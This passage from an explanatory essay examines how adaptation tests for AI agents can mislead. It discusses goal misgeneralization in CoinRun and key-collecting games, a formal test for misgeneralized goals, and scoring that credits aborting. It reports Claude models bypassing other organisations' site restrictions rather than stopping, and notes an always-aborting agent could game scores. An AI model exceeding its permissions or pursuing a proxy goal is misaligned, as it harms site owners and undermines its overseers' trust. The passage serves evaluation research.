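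An agent can also succeed because of a wrong diagnosis. In another campaign, advanced enemy jets appeared and shot down HYDRA's aircraft. HYDRA often attributed the losses to ground missiles with a longer range, so it routed its aircraft away from the missiles and happened to avoid the jets too. This would count as successful adaptation in a score. If the jets later moved to the new route, HYDRA's diagnosis would not explain the new losses.

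A more serious possibility is that the agent has learned the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still crossed the level competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They had learned to go right, because that had always earned the reward.

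This can be hard to recognise from a score that looks like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, an agent with this training got the coin in 59% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues allowed for lucky collisions by calculating how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would run into it.

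They also give a formal test for whether an agent that scores badly is pursuing a different goal or has simply stopped playing sensibly. Let τ be the series of situations and actions in a game. The test compares two probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over the possible goals R,

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over the possible policies d.

Here η is how likely each goal or policy seemed beforehand. p_agt is high if the agent behaves as if it pursues a goal, and p_dev covers policies that nobody has optimised for anything. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low in the changed world but p_agt is higher than p_dev on average. A CoinRun agent that skilfully jumps over every obstacle but misses the coin meets this definition, but one that keeps walking into a wall probably doesn't.

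Varied training helps only if it separates the goal from the shortcut. Langosco and colleagues' training levels had many different layouts, yet the agents still learned to move right instead of seeking the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to cope with a coin anywhere. The researchers knew which pattern to break in both cases, but the data from millions of miles of driving may contain a similar pattern that nobody has noticed.

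The shortcut can also be an intermediate goal, such as collecting keys. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest required a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although many of the keys were now useless. Blüml and colleagues mention a similar error in Kangaroo, where agents prioritized fighting enemies over reaching the joey.

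Langosco and colleagues consider a wrong goal potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because an agent that keeps its skills can do more harm. Better adaptation could add to the danger. If a tester leaves CoinRun's coin at the right-hand end and adds a new kind of obstacle, an agent that quickly learns to jump over it would score highly for adaptation, whether it had learned to seek the coin or only to go right. Testers therefore need trials that move the goal as well as trials that change the obstacles.

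### When the right response is to stop

In NovelGym, an agent that breaks through the new fences around the trees counts as having adapted. On a real farm, someone would have put the fence there, so the agent should probably ask before breaking it.

Results outside games suggest that this distinction matters. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on other organisations' websites. In most cases, the company said, the models had worked around a restriction instead of stopping when they couldn't finish a task.

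HYDRA's mission with the protected site shows that a success score can be misleading. In the high-fidelity simulator, HYDRA destroyed the target in only 5% of the changed battles, which would look like a failure to adapt. But it also hit the protected site in only 5% of them, while the control agent hit it every time. The developers had decided in advance that HYDRA should abort such missions, so it had to work out where the site was but didn't have to decide whether to stop.

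Chadwick and colleagues' scoring gives some credit for stopping. The agent gets one point for destroying the target without losses, half a point for aborting without losses, and nothing for failing. If it expects an attack to succeed with probability p, attacking earns p points on average, so it should attack whenever p is above 0.5. That threshold is too low if failure does lasting harm. If a failed attack cost L points instead of earning zero, the agent should attack only when

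p > (0.5 + L) / (1 + L).

With L = 4, the agent would need to be more than 90% sure of success. The scoring counts an abort as evidence that the agent detected and understood the change. An agent that aborted every mission would therefore score half a point each time and appear to understand every change.

The usual criteria for a good test make it harder to measure whether an agent knows when to stop. One of Dannenhauer and colleagues' filters removes changes after which no strategy beats the old one. If the score gives no credit for stopping, this filter removes many of the situations in which stopping is the right response.

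Testers could instead mix changes that the agent can safely overcome with others that make the task impossible or forbid the only way to complete it. The agent could also stop and ask, for a small penalty. Testers would then report the share of the safe tasks that the agent completed and the share of the others in which it stopped. Neither an agent that always stopped nor one that never did would score well on both.
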